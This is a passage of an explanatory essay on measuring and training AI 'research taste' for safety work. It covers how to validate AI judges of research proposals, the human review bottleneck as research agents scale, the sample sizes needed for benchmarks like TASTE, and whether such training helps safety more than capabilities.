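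None of these checks reliably finds good ideas that a judge has rejected. A team can look for them by carrying out a random sample of rejected proposals. If all eight proposals in a sample fail, the success rate among rejected proposals could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit with 95% confidence). Thirty failures with no successes would lower the limit to about 10%. Carrying out rejected proposals is expensive, so a team may prefer to keep a list of them and see whether other researchers succeed with them. Zhong and colleagues do something similar by updating the IdeaTaste leaderboard as researchers publish new papers.

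### Human review as the bottleneck

All of these checks take people's time. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck as its staff produce more code with Claude, and that staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. By mid-August 2026, research agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

If checking takes a fifth as long as the agents' work, someone who supervises 3.1 agent-days of work each day needs about 5 hours to review it. Ten agent-days would take 16 hours. Agents will also get faster, so reviewers will have to skip most of the work or read it less carefully.

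Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents flag their important decisions so that reviewers know where to look. They also suggest having an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its findings. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the original conclusions, and its accuracy would measure how well the new studies reflect them. People could then check a few studies closely instead of skimming hundreds.

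Both suggestions rely on an agent to judge what is important, which is part of the taste in question. The condensed studies could also reproduce a mistake that runs through the original research, since the second agent only has to predict the conclusions, true or not. A reviewer could guard against poor selection by also reading a few randomly chosen decisions. If these mattered as much as those the agent pointed out, the reviewer would know not to rely on its selection.

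### How large must a test of taste be?

Before relying on an AI judge, a team would want to know how often it is right. If the judge gets a share p of n independent pairs right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 70% on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. A judge near the bottom of that range would hardly help to filter a long list of proposals, while one near the top would help a lot. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 pairs.

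Comparing two models takes more pairs. If one model is right 70% of the time and the other 75%, and their errors are independent, a test needs about 1,250 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test can be smaller if the models tend to get the same pairs wrong.

Pairs that share a proposal provide less information, because a model that misjudges the proposal will probably get several of its pairs wrong. If a proposal appears in m pairs, and the results on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number right is

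1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent pairs. Baig and colleagues used four of the proposals in TASTE in ten pairs each. If ρ were 0.2, the variance for those pairs would be 2.8 times as large. Even if the other 52 pairs were fully independent, the whole test would be worth little more than 50 independent pairs, and the margin at 70% accuracy would be about 12 points.

A large laboratory could easily run a larger test. Scoring the proposals for TASTE took researchers roughly 90 hours in total, so 320 pairs would take a little over 300 hours at the same rate, or about two months of one person's working time. But more answers from the same few researchers would only give a more precise measure of agreement with those researchers. To find out whether the judge was right, a team would also need more researchers and some results from projects that people had carried out.

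### Would training research taste help safety?

Measuring taste also makes it easier to train. A critic of TASTE objected that it is almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. Better taste might speed up capabilities research as much as safety research, or more.

One of the benchmark's designers replied that nobody knows how well gains on one hard-to-verify test carry over to others. The designer argued that models would probably be much stronger already if gains carried over easily. Tests with clear scores are easier to build than tests based on expert preferences, so by default developers will train models to have good taste where results are easy to verify. A test of hard-to-verify safety research could help correct this imbalance. The designer expected most of the immediate benefit to come from the method of collecting researchers'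 preferences, since TASTE itself is small.

The designer conceded part of the objection. Capabilities research also has hard-to-verify questions, so developers could use the same method there. If there were many such tests, they could train on some and keep the training techniques that also improved results on the rest, which would make taste more likely to carry over in future.

Training on TASTE is useful only if the gains carry over to real safety problems, but training that achieves this may also improve judgement about capabilities research. It gives safety an advantage only if taste carries over better between safety problems than from safety to capabilities. Studies of models trained to judge papers and methods found that some of the improvement carried over to other fields, but they did not compare safety with capabilities.

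Withholding tests like TASTE might not slow capabilities research much, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for most of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If the estimate is roughly right, capabilities research is already accelerating while models' taste on hard-to-verify questions is still poor. Better taste could speed up capabilities research further, but safety research may need it more.

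UK AISI is looking for a benchmark for research advice whose scores don't rise with the general progress that comes from more computing power and training on verifiable tasks. Such a benchmark would measure something that ordinary training misses. Training on it could still improve capabilities research, because the lack of correlation would only show that general progress doesn't improve the advice. Better advice might still contribute to general progress.

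Researchers could test this more directly by training a model on expert preferences between safety proposals, then measuring how much its accuracy improves on new safety proposals and on capabilities proposals. If accuracy rose by ten points on safety and two on capabilities, the training would favour safety. If it rose by about the same amount on both, the critic would have a strong case.

Such an experiment would need much larger tests than TASTE. The designer expects laboratories to try different training methods and keep those that score well. If a laboratory compared 20 equally good methods on 92 pairs, and their errors were independent, the best would score about nine points above average by luck.
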